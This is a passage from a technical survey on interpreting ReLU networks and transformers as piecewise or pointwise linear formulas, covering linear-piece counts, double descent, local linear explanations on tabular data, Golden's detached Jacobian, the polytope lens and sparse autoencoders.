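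If the output changes at a constant rate, D is zero. In the six-unit network, the path from (0, 0.4) to (0, 1) crosses two pieces, with slopes of 1.768 and 2.946, and D is about 0.032. If the two slopes differed by only 0.1, the path would still cross two pieces, but D would be less than 0.003.

They compared the two measures on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Around each of 1,024 training images, they drew a closed path through eight slightly shifted copies of the image. They trained VGG8, a plain eight-layer convolutional network, and ResNet18, an 18-layer network with skip connections. In some runs they replaced a share of the training labels with random ones. A network that fits random labels has to compute a more irregular function, so a good measure of complexity should be higher for such a network.

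With 20% noisy labels, absolute deviation was higher than with clean labels on essentially every path for both networks. The number of pieces was higher on 95% of paths for ResNet18 but on none for VGG8. Within a single trained network, the number of pieces a path crossed was only weakly related to its deviation, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.27 across all networks and training conditions.

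### Double descent

The most informative experiment concerns overparameterisation. In classical statistics, making a model larger first reduces its test error and then increases it, because a large model starts to fit the noise in its training data. With neural networks, the error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can just fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Beyond that size, the network still fits every label, but its test error can fall again, a pattern called double descent.

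Gamba and colleagues reproduced it with versions of ResNet18 of increasing width, up to the standard width of 64. They trained each for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, without data augmentation or explicit regularisation (techniques that push a network towards simpler functions), and averaged the results over three runs.

| Width | Training error | Test error | Number of pieces | Absolute deviation |
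|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | Falls, but stays above 30% | Falls | Rises | Low |
| 4 to 16 | Falls to zero | Rises to its peak | Rises | Rises to its peak |
| 16 to 64 | Zero | Falls again | Rises | Falls |

The number of pieces rose steadily with width, even past width 16, where the test error began to fall. Absolute deviation rose and fell with the test error. Between widths 16 and 64, the networks used increasingly many pieces to compute a function that was increasingly close to a straight line along these paths. Gamba and colleagues conclude that neighbouring pieces become more alike as the network grows. A large network may therefore have a huge number of exact, formally distinct local linear models, many of them nearly identical to their neighbours.

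A low deviation does not prove this reading, though it is the most natural one. A very fine zigzag also stays close to a straight line, even though its slope changes sharply at every corner. The difference matters when the coefficients are used as an explanation, because one list of coefficients will serve a whole neighbourhood if neighbouring formulas are nearly equal, whereas in a zigzag the coefficients would change drastically from piece to piece while the output hardly changed. Comparing the coefficients of adjacent pieces would distinguish the two cases.

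Like the Lipschitz constant, absolute deviation depends on the scale of the scores, so multiplying all the scores by ten increases it tenfold without changing any decision. The paths cover only small shifts of training images, so the networks could behave differently elsewhere. Gamba and colleagues present the measure as a check on piece counting, not as a new predictor of test error.

### Piece counts in recent studies

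Two studies from 2026 show how the number of linear pieces varies with the training method and the task. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) compares supervised training, which uses labels, with self-supervised training, which does not. Contrastive self-supervised methods (here SimCLR and MoCo) train the network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image and different outputs for different images. Self-distillation methods (here SimSiam and BYOL) train it only to give similar outputs for the two altered versions.

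They trained the same core network with each method for 100 epochs. Then they counted the pieces on a flat slice of the input space through three images from different classes, using SplineCam, a program that finds these pieces exactly. The table gives the results for MNIST and for FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. SupCon and triplet loss are supervised methods that use labels to decide which images should have similar outputs.

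| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST pieces | FashionMNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (supervised) | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| Triplet loss (supervised) | 85.3% | 7,365 | 82.0% | 41,413 |
| SupCon (supervised) | 85.6% | 11,349 | 80.7% | 40,988 |
| SimCLR | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
| MoCo | 66.4% | 8,731 | 70.9% | 35,996 |
| SimSiam | 79.2% | 3,653 | 75.2% | 10,731 |
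| BYOL | 67.7% | 3,730 | 76.4% | 20,946 |

Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised networks need substantially fewer pieces than supervised ones for comparable accuracy. Their fairest comparison is between two networks with nearly equal accuracy on MNIST. SupCon, which is supervised, had about 7,200 pieces when it reached 83.7%, while SimCLR, which is self-supervised, had 4,297 at 83.5%. But the self-supervised networks finished with lower accuracy than the supervised ones on both MNIST and FashionMNIST, and all the MNIST accuracies are low, since good networks exceed 99%. The number of pieces is also a poor guide to accuracy. MoCo had more pieces than any other self-supervised method on both datasets and the lowest accuracy. On FashionMNIST, the network trained with triplet loss had about half as many pieces as the ordinary classifier but was more accurate.

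The count was more useful as an early warning of collapse, a failure of self-distillation in which the network ends up giving nearly the same output for every image. Muthivhi and van Zyl caused a collapse by removing a part of SimSiam that normally prevents it. After about 150 training steps, only 5% of the original pieces remained. The spread of the network's outputs, a standard warning sign, did not begin its gradual decline until step 400.

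Qi and colleagues kept the network the same and made the task harder by increasing the number of training points. Like Hanin and Rolnick, they trained a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units on random points with random labels. They counted every piece in the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, which contained all the data. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Training points | Pieces before training | After 1,000 epochs | After 50,000 epochs |
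|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,784 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 2,730 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 2,233 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,360 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 97 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 44 | 41 |

The final count rises as the number of training points increases to 500, then falls. With 10,000 points, the trained network has fewer than a twentieth of the pieces it started with. Qi and colleagues also found a drop when they changed the training set-up. With 5,000 points and 10,000 epochs, the original set-up ended with 452 pieces, a different way of setting the initial weights with 579, and a different version of gradient descent with 962, all below the starting count. In a similar experiment with three inputs, 100 epochs of training reduced the count for the same three layers from about 12,660 to 12,209 with 10,000 points, and to 6,163 with 100,000.

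Qi and colleagues call this effect expressivity saturation and say that harder tasks lead to fewer pieces. Their plots for 10,000 points show that the network never formed a useful boundary between the two classes. The 41 pieces therefore belong to a network that had failed to learn the labels, and they are not evidence that a hard task can be solved with fewer pieces. Hanin and Rolnick's experiment fits this explanation, since their counts rose with memorisation until training broke down. Random labels are also an unusual kind of difficulty because they contain no pattern, and Qi and colleagues do not claim that the effect carries over to structured data or larger networks.

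## Does an exact linear formula for every input make a network interpretable?

Whether anyone can use a network's local linear models depends less on how many pieces exist in total than on how the data spread over them. Sudjianto and colleagues unwrapped networks trained on four small datasets:

- ChirpWave is artificial, with one input and an output that follows a wave with random noise added. The wave oscillates faster towards one end.
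- CoCircles consists of points scattered around two concentric rings, and the network has to tell which ring a point belongs to.
- BostonHouse gives house prices in Boston, with 13 features to predict them from.
- FicoHeloc contains credit records that FICO released for a 2018 challenge on explainable machine learning.

They trained each network on 80% of the rows. The networks had four hidden layers of 40 units, except the one for BostonHouse, which had two layers of 20. The weight counts in the table follow from those sizes.

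| Dataset | Inputs | Training rows | Weights and biases | Local linear models | Rows per model | Pieces with a single row or class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChirpWave | 1 | 1,600 | 5,041 | 64 | 25 | not given |
| CoCircles | 2 | 1,600 | 5,081 | 530 | 3.0 | 84.9% |
| BostonHouse | 13 | 404 | 721 | 155 | 2.6 | 52.9% |
| FicoHeloc | 35 | 7,896 | 6,401 | 7,423 | 1.06 | 98.2% |

The percentages in the last column are shares of pieces, not of rows. On CoCircles, the five largest pieces held 234 of the 1,600 training points, so the data were less scattered than 84.9% suggests. But the FicoHeloc data were scattered. The 7,896 rows occupied 7,423 pieces, so at least 6,950 rows (88%) must have been alone in their piece.

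Sudjianto and colleagues attribute these tiny pieces to overparameterisation. The CoCircles network is overparameterised, with about three times as many weights as training rows. The FicoHeloc network has fewer weights than rows, so it is overparameterised only in the looser sense of having more weights than the task needs. They found that a single logistic regression with 36 coefficients was enough for FicoHeloc.

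### Later networks

These were small networks, trained in 2020. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, repeated the exercise on five other datasets, using even smaller networks of three depths. Iris contains measurements of flowers, Seeds contains measurements of wheat kernels, and Spambase contains features of emails. The other two are a set of phone motion-sensor data that records whether the owner was standing or walking, and a health survey about diabetes.

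| Dataset | Inputs | Training rows | Pieces, one layer (8 units) | Pieces, two layers (8 and 4) | Pieces, three layers (16, 8 and 4) | Rows per piece, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 120 | 12 | 17 | 35 | 3.4 |
| Seeds | 7 | 168 | 26 | 33 | 52 | 3.2 |
| Phone sensors | 6 | 25,592 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 | 21 |
| Health survey | 16 | 202,944 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 | 139 |
| Spambase | 57 | 3,680 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 | 1.9 |

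Overparameterisation does not explain this pattern. The three-layer network for Spambase has about 1,100 weights, less than a third of the number of training rows, yet it has more than one formula for every two emails. The three-layer network for Iris has more than twice as many weights as training rows but only 35 formulas. The number of inputs seems to matter more, which fits the theory in the previous section, where the number of inputs is an exponent.

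Images have far more inputs than any of these tables. Barua and colleagues trained networks on the raw pixels of MNIST and found between 9,921 and 9,996 pieces, nearly one for every image they examined. On FashionMNIST, they found between 4,220 and 8,678.

### A list as long as the data

If understanding requires a compact description, as Lillicrap and Kording assume, a list with one formula per row does not help. Unwrapping the FicoHeloc network produced a list of 7,423 × 36 = 267,228 numbers. That is about 42 times as many as the network contains (6,401) and nearly as many as the training data contain (284,256, counting the labels).

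For the simpler datasets, however, the formulas contain fewer numbers than the network. The 64 formulas for ChirpWave contain only 128 numbers, compared with 5,041 in the network, and drawing them as 64 straight segments on a graph shows what they do. The CoCircles list has 1,590 numbers, less than a third of the network's total, and can also be drawn. For BostonHouse, the list is larger than the network, with 2,170 numbers compared with 721.

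These totals don't include the boundaries of the pieces, which a reader would need to find the right formula for an input. With one input, the boundaries are the points where the segments meet, but a piece of the FicoHeloc network is defined by up to 160 inequalities, one per hidden unit, each with up to 36 numbers. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) describes the piecewise picture as a simple way to think about these networks, but calls listing every formula "wildly impractical".

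A long list of formulas can still be simple if many of them are nearly the same. Sudjianto and colleagues took the formulas from the ten largest FicoHeloc pieces and tested each one on its own piece and on the whole training set. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Most of the formulas did well on the whole training set, including some that did poorly on their own piece, and their coefficients were similar. The formulas were largely small variations on one formula, which could replace most of the list.

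On CoCircles, the five largest formulas had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.92 on their own pieces but about 0.50 on the full training set. This is expected, because a straight line cannot separate a ring from another ring inside it. The 530 formulas cannot be reduced to a single linear one, even though the rule behind them, "measure the distance from the centre", is short.

The compression argument is therefore a sound objection to describing the network as a list of formulas. It does not prove that the network has no compact description, because the shortest one may take another form. The evidence of repetition on FicoHeloc is also limited, since only about 134 of the 7,423 pieces contained rows of both classes and nobody reports how similar the coefficients were on the rest.

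Cheng, Na and Li (2026) argue in *REALM* that when almost every input has its own activation pattern, the explanations are too local to compare easily. If two loan applicants get different formulas, their scores may differ because of their circumstances, the coefficients or both.

### Checking a formula against the data

A FicoHeloc formula has 35 coefficients and a constant. If its piece contains only one training row, a reader can use that row to check only the score the formula gives it. Any other 35 coefficients would give the same score with a suitable constant. The coefficients describe how the score would change for a slightly different borrower, but the piece contains no other training borrower to compare with. A piece with several rows of one class has a similar problem. If all the borrowers in it defaulted, a reader cannot tell from their records what distinguishes borrowers who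 default from those who repay.

Larger pieces are only a little better. The five largest pieces for BostonHouse contained 20, 17, 14, 12 and 12 rows. Each formula has 14 numbers to check, so only two of the 155 pieces had more rows than their formulas had numbers. Sudjianto and colleagues call the formulas on the smallest pieces unreliable and restrict local interpretation to pieces with enough data. When they later merge pieces into groups, they suggest 30 rows as the dividing line between small and large groups. By that standard, four of the original CoCircles pieces and none of the BostonHouse pieces would count as large.

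One reply is that the network did not learn these coefficients from one row. All the formulas come from the same weights, which training adjusted to fit the whole dataset, so information from one piece can improve the formula on another. The test results support this. The FicoHeloc network had an AUC of 0.833 on training rows and 0.798 on test rows, although few test rows can have landed in a piece that held any training data. (At most 12% of the training rows shared a piece with another training row, and new rows are unlikely to do better.)

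But good predictions do not show that each coefficient is reliable, because many different coefficients can give nearly the same predictions, particularly when the inputs are correlated. The formula describes the network exactly even on a piece that contains no data, but using it as evidence about borrowers, for instance that a higher debt ratio raises the risk of default, requires support from data. The description is enough for an applicant who wants to know why the model refused a loan, while a bank that wants to know whether the model is sound also needs the evidence.

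A list of formulas extracted from the training data also may not cover new inputs. In Barua and colleagues' three-layer Spambase network, the 921 test emails fell into 507 pieces, 235 of which had contained no training email. At least a quarter of the test emails therefore had no formula on the list.

### Why this formula applies

A local linear model gives the score for an input but does not show why that formula applies rather than a neighbouring one. The activation pattern determines which formula applies. When all the training rows in a piece belong to one class, the pattern may be more informative than the formula, since knowing a training row's piece is enough to know its label.

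Chu and colleagues therefore also reported the boundaries of the region where the linear formula holds. But each boundary makes the explanation longer and is much harder to read than a condition such as "income below 30,000".

Cheng and colleagues first train a network with one wide hidden layer to imitate a deeper network. They then sort its activation patterns into a chosen number of groups and fit one linear model to each. A separate logistic regression, which they call the explanatory gate, predicts an input's group directly from its features, so the coefficients show which features put the input in that group. The explanation therefore covers both the choice of linear model and the score.

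The gate recovered the groups almost perfectly for a dataset of forest types sorted into 30 groups, with an AUC of 1.000 after rounding, but its AUC was only 0.738 for California house prices sorted into 150 groups. Cheng and colleagues attribute the lower score to the larger and more fragmented partition, which seems likely, though the two datasets differ in other ways. Even 150 groups is about a fiftieth of the number of pieces that FicoHeloc rows occupied.

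The gate also makes the explanations inexact, because it only approximates the assignment of inputs to groups. When it picks the wrong group, the explanation is wrong. In a variant of the method, the gate assigns the inputs itself, which removes that error. The explanation is then exact for the new model but not for the original network.

### Coefficients and concepts

The inputs in tabular data usually have names that people already understand. On the Iris dataset, Barua and colleagues found a piece of the two-layer network in which 90% of the flowers were *virginica*, and petal length and width were the most influential features. In another piece, where most of the flowers were *versicolor*, sepal length mattered most. A botanist could check either finding against what they know about the flowers.

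By contrast, no individual pixel means "loop" or "crossbar". On a single linear piece, a classifier for 28 by 28 images and ten classes has 7,840 coefficients, each giving the effect of brightening one pixel on one class's score. Shifting a 7 slightly moves its strokes onto different pixels, so its shape is not a property of any particular pixel. A viewer who displays the coefficients as a picture may recognise a shape in it, but the viewer has to supply that concept because the formula only describes the effects of individual pixels.

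Using learned features as inputs can reduce the number of linear pieces, but the features themselves then need interpreting. Barua and colleagues also passed MNIST images through convolutional layers that reduced each one to 128 numbers, and unwrapped only the layers after that. The number of pieces fell to between 3,227 and 6,623, but the formulas were then linear in the 128 unnamed numbers rather than in the pixels. The MNIST experiment of Cheng and colleagues has the same problem. One of their gate's features, labelled g_613, has a coefficient of +0.67 for one group of images and −0.70 for another. The label refers to a position in a convolutional layer's output, and the coefficients do not reveal what the feature detects.

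When Cheng and colleagues looked at the images in each group, they could often describe what the images had in common. One group of handwritten 1s was strongly slanted and another had thin upright strokes. On CIFAR-10, some groups contained close-ups of dogs' faces and others showed the whole animal. The researchers based these descriptions on a few images from selected groups, and people easily find themes in small samples. Still, the activation patterns seem to capture some distinctions that people can recognise, even when the coefficients don't show what those distinctions are.

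### One formula for one decision

Most of these objections concern the list as a whole. Someone who wants an explanation of one decision needs only one formula, not the other 7,422. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021) gives ReLU networks with sparse weights four stars for local interpretability and two and a half for global. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they reflect the same difference between explaining one decision and explaining the whole network.

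Several methods use the formulas locally. Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, group inputs by activation pattern and read the importance of each feature from the group's formula, which they demonstrate on data about Titanic passengers. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) analyses a prediction using the local linear model for that input. *Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) obtains the coefficients of the local formula by taking gradients with respect to the inputs.

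The formula can be used to answer some questions about a single decision exactly. If a feature has a coefficient of −0.4, raising that feature by 0.5 lowers the score by 0.2, as long as the input stays in the same linear piece. Barua and colleagues call this "exact what-if analysis". LIME and SHAP cannot guarantee an exact answer because they rely on sampling.

Sampling also makes their explanations vary from run to run. Barua and colleagues explained 15 test inputs from each dataset 50 times with different random seeds, using the same three-layer networks throughout. They measured how well the feature rankings agreed between runs by rank correlation, where 1 means the order was always the same and 0 means the orders were unrelated.

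| Dataset | Inputs | LIME | SHAP | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.677 | 0.941 | 1.000 |
| Seeds | 7 | 0.671 | 0.915 | 1.000 |
| Phone sensors | 6 | 0.669 | 0.807 | 1.000 |
| Health survey | 16 | 0.732 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| Spambase | 57 | 0.094 | 0.508 | 1.000 |

On Spambase, running LIME twice on the same email would have given two nearly unrelated rankings of its 57 features. The exact formula gives the same result every time, which is a real advantage, but its perfect scores in the last column are expected because the calculation has no random step. The comparison also keeps the network fixed. If the developers retrained it from different starting weights, the formulas would change, and Sudjianto and colleagues note that even the number of pieces depends on where training ends.

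An exact coefficient can mislead even when it is perfectly repeatable. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and three hidden units. The two first-layer units compute ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4). A second-layer unit takes the first output, subtracts the second and adds 2. The network's score is that unit's output minus 1, and a positive score means the positive class.

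At the input (1, 4.5), all three units are on, and the formula is

(x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂ − 4) + 2 − 1 = 5 − 2x₁.

The score is 3, and x₂ has a coefficient of zero even though it feeds both first-layer units, which change the score in opposite directions. With the constants added, the unit x₂ − x₁ alone would give a score of 4.5 and the positive class, while x₁ + x₂ − 4 alone would give −0.5 and the negative class. Lim and colleagues call the combined explanation inconsistent and recommend explaining the decision through the units that support the predicted class.

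Zero correctly describes how the score responds to small changes in x₂, so "inconsistent" is too strong. But it is a poor account of how the network arrived at the score. It also stops being correct as soon as x₂ falls below 3, where the unit computing x₁ + x₂ − 4 switches off. The formula then becomes x₂ − x₁ + 1, in which x₂ matters as much as x₁, so the zero coefficient did not mean that x₂ was irrelevant.

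The alternative method of Lim and colleagues keeps only units whose contribution to the predicted class is above a threshold, and the user sets how many layers and how many units per layer to include. Different settings can produce different explanations of the same prediction, a drawback the full local linear model avoids because it has no such settings.

### Similar inputs and similar coefficients

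Two inputs in the same piece always get the same coefficients, so the farther an input is from the edge of its piece, the more it can change without its coefficients changing. Barua and colleagues estimated this distance for the 30 test flowers in Iris, with the features rescaled so that one unit equals one standard deviation. In the network with one hidden layer, only 8 of the 30 flowers (26.7%) were guaranteed to stay in the same piece when moved half a unit in any direction. With three hidden layers, only 2 flowers (6.7%) were.

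The single-layer figure is sound, but the three-layer figure is doubtful. Barua and colleagues calculate the distance to a unit's boundary by dividing the unit's sum by the size of its incoming weights. This gives a distance in the input space for a first-layer unit, but for a deeper unit it gives a distance in the previous layer's outputs, which can be larger or smaller than the corresponding change in the flower's measurements. A correct calculation would divide by the size of the gradient of the unit's sum with respect to the input.

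Crossing an edge does no harm if the coefficients on the other side are similar, but the piecewise structure doesn't guarantee that. The fine zigzag mentioned in the previous section is an extreme case. If its slopes alternate between 11 and −9 on segments 0.001 wide, the exact formula for one input shows the score rising steeply with the feature, while the exact formula for a neighbour 0.001 away shows it falling steeply.

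Depth makes such behaviour more likely. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) reports that as plain networks get deeper, their gradients increasingly resemble white noise, a random signal in which neighbouring values are unrelated. Skip connections greatly reduce the effect. The paper's aim was to explain why residual networks perform so well, and it left open how shattering affects training. The coefficients of a local linear model are gradients, so shattering means that neighbouring inputs get unrelated explanations.

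Each coefficient is a sum over the paths of active units from an input feature to the output. For a rough calculation, suppose two similar inputs activate equally many units in every layer and have 90% of them in common. With four hidden layers, they share 0.9⁴, or 66%, of their active paths. With 50 hidden layers, they share 0.5%, so their coefficients are sums over almost entirely different paths. Skip connections add shorter paths, which are less likely to differ because they pass through fewer units.

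In 2017, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou exploited this instability by finding small changes to images that left the predicted label the same but greatly altered the explanation. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker could choose what the altered explanation would look like. They traced the weakness to how sharply the network's output surface curves, and proposed replacing the ReLU with a smooth version when computing explanations. In a ReLU network, the output surface bends only at the boundaries between linear pieces. Smoothing the ReLU spreads out the bending, so the explanation no longer depends on which side of a boundary the input falls on. This explanation is steadier, but it is no longer the exact gradient of the original network.

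Coefficients do not always vary this wildly. In the widest networks that Gamba and colleagues tested, neighbouring formulas were probably alike. The similar coefficients on the largest FicoHeloc pieces are more direct evidence. The coefficients on CoCircles pointed in every direction, but this was unavoidable because the direction from one ring to the other changes all the way round the circle. A change in coefficients is a problem only when it is much larger than the function's overall shape requires.

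Grouping pieces can also make explanations steadier, since inputs in the same group share a formula, but an input near the edge of a group can still switch. Cheng and colleagues analyse an idealised version of this. Each of K groups has a list of weights vₖ, and an input x goes to the group with the highest score vₖ·x. Let m be the gap between the highest score and the second highest. A change to the input cannot move it to another group if the size of the change is less than

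m / (the largest distance between the winning group's weights and any other group's).

This is the rule from the first section, margin divided by steepness, applied to the choice of explanation instead of the prediction.

For random changes, they derive a bound on the probability of a switch. Let σ be the typical size of the change in each input and B an upper limit on the size of the weights vₖ. The bound guarantees something only if

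m > 2σB√(2 log(K − 1)).

The margin needed rises slowly with the number of groups. It increases by a factor of 1.9 from 5 groups to 150, and by a factor of 2.5 from 5 to 7,423, the number needed to give every FicoHeloc piece its own group. These factors apply if m stays the same, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that changing K may change the margins too. Adding groups puts more boundaries among the same data, so a typical input will probably have a smaller margin, and its explanation may become less stable than the slow rise in the required margin suggests.

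## Can a language model be explained by rewriting it as a linear formula?

Most language models are transformers, and a transformer has no linear pieces. It splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. A stack of layers repeatedly updates these lists, and the model uses the final one to score every token that could come next. Three operations inside the layers bend continuously instead of switching between straight segments:

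- Attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it. For every earlier token, the layer computes a list called a value, which is linear in that token's numbers. It then adds up the values, multiplying each by an attention weight that comes from a softmax. The attention weights depend on the input too, so the result is not linear.
- Normalisation divides a list by a measure of its own size. Doubling every number in the list leaves the result unchanged, whereas multiplication by a fixed matrix would double it.
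- Smooth activation functions take the place of the ReLU. One of them, Swish, multiplies a unit's sum x by sigmoid(x), which rises gradually from 0 to 1 as x increases. The unit is never simply on or off.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found exact linear formulas for large language models, but each formula applies to a single input text. A revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, drops "locally" from the title and describes the models as "pointwise" linear.

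### The detached Jacobian

Each of the three operations has the form A(x) · x, where A(x) is a multiplier that depends on the input. In Swish the multiplier is sigmoid(x), in normalisation it is one divided by the size of the list, and in attention it comes from the attention weights. Golden freezes every multiplier at the value it takes for one text:

1. Run the text through the model and record the multipliers.
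2. Treat them as constants, so that only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers remain.
3. Have the software calculate how each number in the model's final list depends on each number in each token's embedding.

This gives one matrix per token. Golden calls the set of matrices the detached Jacobian, because a Jacobian is a table of slopes and "detach" is the software command for treating a quantity as constant. Multiplying each token's embedding xᵢ by its matrix Jᵢ and adding the results gives the model's final list y:

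y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ.

The formula needs no constant because the linear layers in these models have no biases. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, an embedding has 3,072 numbers, so each matrix has about 9.4 million entries. The eight matrices for an eight-token text therefore contain about 75 million numbers, which took around 10 seconds to compute on one graphics processor.

For models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, the preprint reports a reconstruction error, relative to the output, of about 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic and about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic. The revised version reports an error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic. Because the error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, it is rounding error, and the formula is algebraically exact. But the algebra guarantees this match, as it does for OpenBox.

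A single Swish unit shows how this differs from a linear piece. At x = 2, sigmoid(x) is 0.881, so the frozen formula is 0.881x. The tangent, which matches the curve's value and slope at x = 2, is 1.091x − 0.420.

| x | Swish(x) | Frozen formula | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 1.871 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.671 |

Both formulas are exact at x = 2, but only the tangent correctly predicts the effect of a small change in x. The frozen formula underestimates it by about a fifth because it treats sigmoid(x) as constant. Unlike the coefficients on a linear piece, those in the detached Jacobian are not the gradient, so they do not show how the output would respond to a slightly different input.

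Golden also tested the ordinary Jacobian, which does contain the true slopes, and found that multiplying it by the input did not reproduce the output. That test leaves out the tangent's constant term, and adding it would make the ordinary Jacobian match exactly at that one input too. The detached version has the advantage of dividing the whole output among the tokens, with no constant left to explain.

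### What an exact match proves

For any non-zero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/(xᵀx) turns x into y. For example, if the input is (1, 2) and the output is 3, the coefficients (0.6, 1.2) work because 0.6 × 1 + 1.2 × 2 = 3, and so do (3, 0) and (1, 1). Anyone who knows the input and output can write down such a matrix without examining the model, so reproducing the output exactly at one input reveals nothing about how the model works. The detached Jacobian is more interesting only because its entries come from the model's weights.

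A linear formula that matches the model exactly at one input is not unique. Suppose a model computes x₁ × x₂ and the input is (2, 3). Freezing x₁ at 2 gives the formula 2x₂, which attributes the whole output of 6 to x₂. Freezing x₂ at 3 gives 3x₁, which attributes all of it to x₁. Both formulas are exact at that input. Golden makes this choice at every attention layer by freezing the attention weights and keeping the values, so a word gets no credit for affecting which other words the model attends to. By contrast, a ReLU network has only one correct linear formula on each piece of its input space.

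Golden's main findings come from a singular value decomposition of the matrices, which splits each matrix into pairs of input and output directions and gives each pair a strength. Golden translated the strongest directions into words by finding the tokens closest to them. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The output directions gave words such as "most" and "first", while the input directions gave "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words that had no clear connection to the text.

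Very few directions also dominated the matrices. Golden measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the directions' squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. A value of 1 means that only one direction has any effect. Across 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Golden concludes that language models operate in "extremely low-dimensional subspaces".

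The matrix yxᵀ/(xᵀx) would give much the same results in these tests. Its stable rank is exactly 1, its only output direction is y, which points towards the predicted word, and its only input direction is x, which points towards the words of the text. Finding the prediction and the prompt in the strongest directions is therefore weak evidence about how the model works internally. The weaker directions are more informative, since yxᵀ/(xᵀx) has none. In the last layers of Qwen 3 14B, the words associated with them included "coast", "span" and "deck", which fit a sentence about a bridge, and "Kuwait" and "Nile", which Golden reads as places with notable bridges. But readers can find a connection like that for many words, and Golden left the early layers out of the tables because their words were unintelligible.

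Golden's steering experiment has a similar weakness. The method takes a matrix from a middle layer while the model reads "The Golden Gate", applies it to a different text and mixes the result into that layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden treats this as validation that the matrices capture meaning, but gives only three examples, one from each of three models, and compares them only with unsteered text. The trivial matrix for the same phrase would also push the layer towards "Bridge" or directly away from it, depending on the new text. Using it as a control would show whether the detached Jacobian adds anything.

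Golden acknowledges that the matrices change drastically a short distance from the original input, but argues that nobody needs to know what happens between token embeddings because a language model only receives embeddings of actual tokens. People do need to know what happens when one word replaces another, though, and the frozen formula does not show that either. Changing "Marin" to "Oakland" alters the attention weights and the other multipliers, so the new input requires a new formula, whereas inputs on the same linear piece of a ReLU network share one.

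Some work from 2026 gives up exactness to get a formula that applies to more inputs. The Jacobian lens, which *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses and credits to Gurnee and colleagues, replaces all the layers after a chosen one with a single linear map, an average of ordinary Jacobians over many prompts and token positions. The map shows which words the model is disposed to produce. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) looks for one linear map that works for every image when a model answers a given question, and notes that estimates from a single image are noisy because the model is nonlinear. Researchers can test these approximate maps on inputs that were not used to build them.

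### Grouping pieces by similarity

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues looked for units larger than a single linear piece. Individual neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 seems to respond to both dog noses and metal poles. Black and colleagues proposed that a feature is a group of nearby pieces that transform their inputs in similar ways.

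They compared pieces by counting the units whose on/off states differ. Two neighbouring pieces usually differ in one unit, so their formulas should be similar unless that unit has unusually large weights. This gave three predictions, which they tested on InceptionV1 and, in part, on the language model GPT-2:

- A group of similar activation patterns should have a single meaning, even where a neuron has several. Most of the groups they inspected did. One GPT-2 group contained "http" and "https", and another contained terms for patients in medical trials.
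- Boundaries should be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They were, but the difference was small. It grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network.
- When someone scales a layer's activity up or down, the predicted class should change where boundaries are dense. This only partly held. Boundaries were dense on the way down towards zero, but the class also changed often on the way up, where there were few boundaries.

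The first result is the least decisive. Black and colleagues point out that any small enough region of a fairly smooth function should have one meaning, and grouping the raw activity instead of the on/off patterns also worked. They also found individual directions in GPT-2 that kept one meaning across many pieces, which fits the simpler view that features are directions. GPT-2 has a smooth activation function, so its "pieces" are approximate. They were "not sure" whether the approach was worth its extra complexity.

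### Sparse features

Much of the later work kept the idea that features are directions and tried to find those directions automatically. It starts from the hypothesis of superposition, according to which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. This works if only a few features are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo the overlap. For a layer's activity x, it computes

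x̂ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec,

where TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Each column of W_dec is a candidate feature, and there are many more columns than units in the layer. A transcoder has the same form but predicts the output of a part of the model from that part's input, so it imitates the computation and not just the result.

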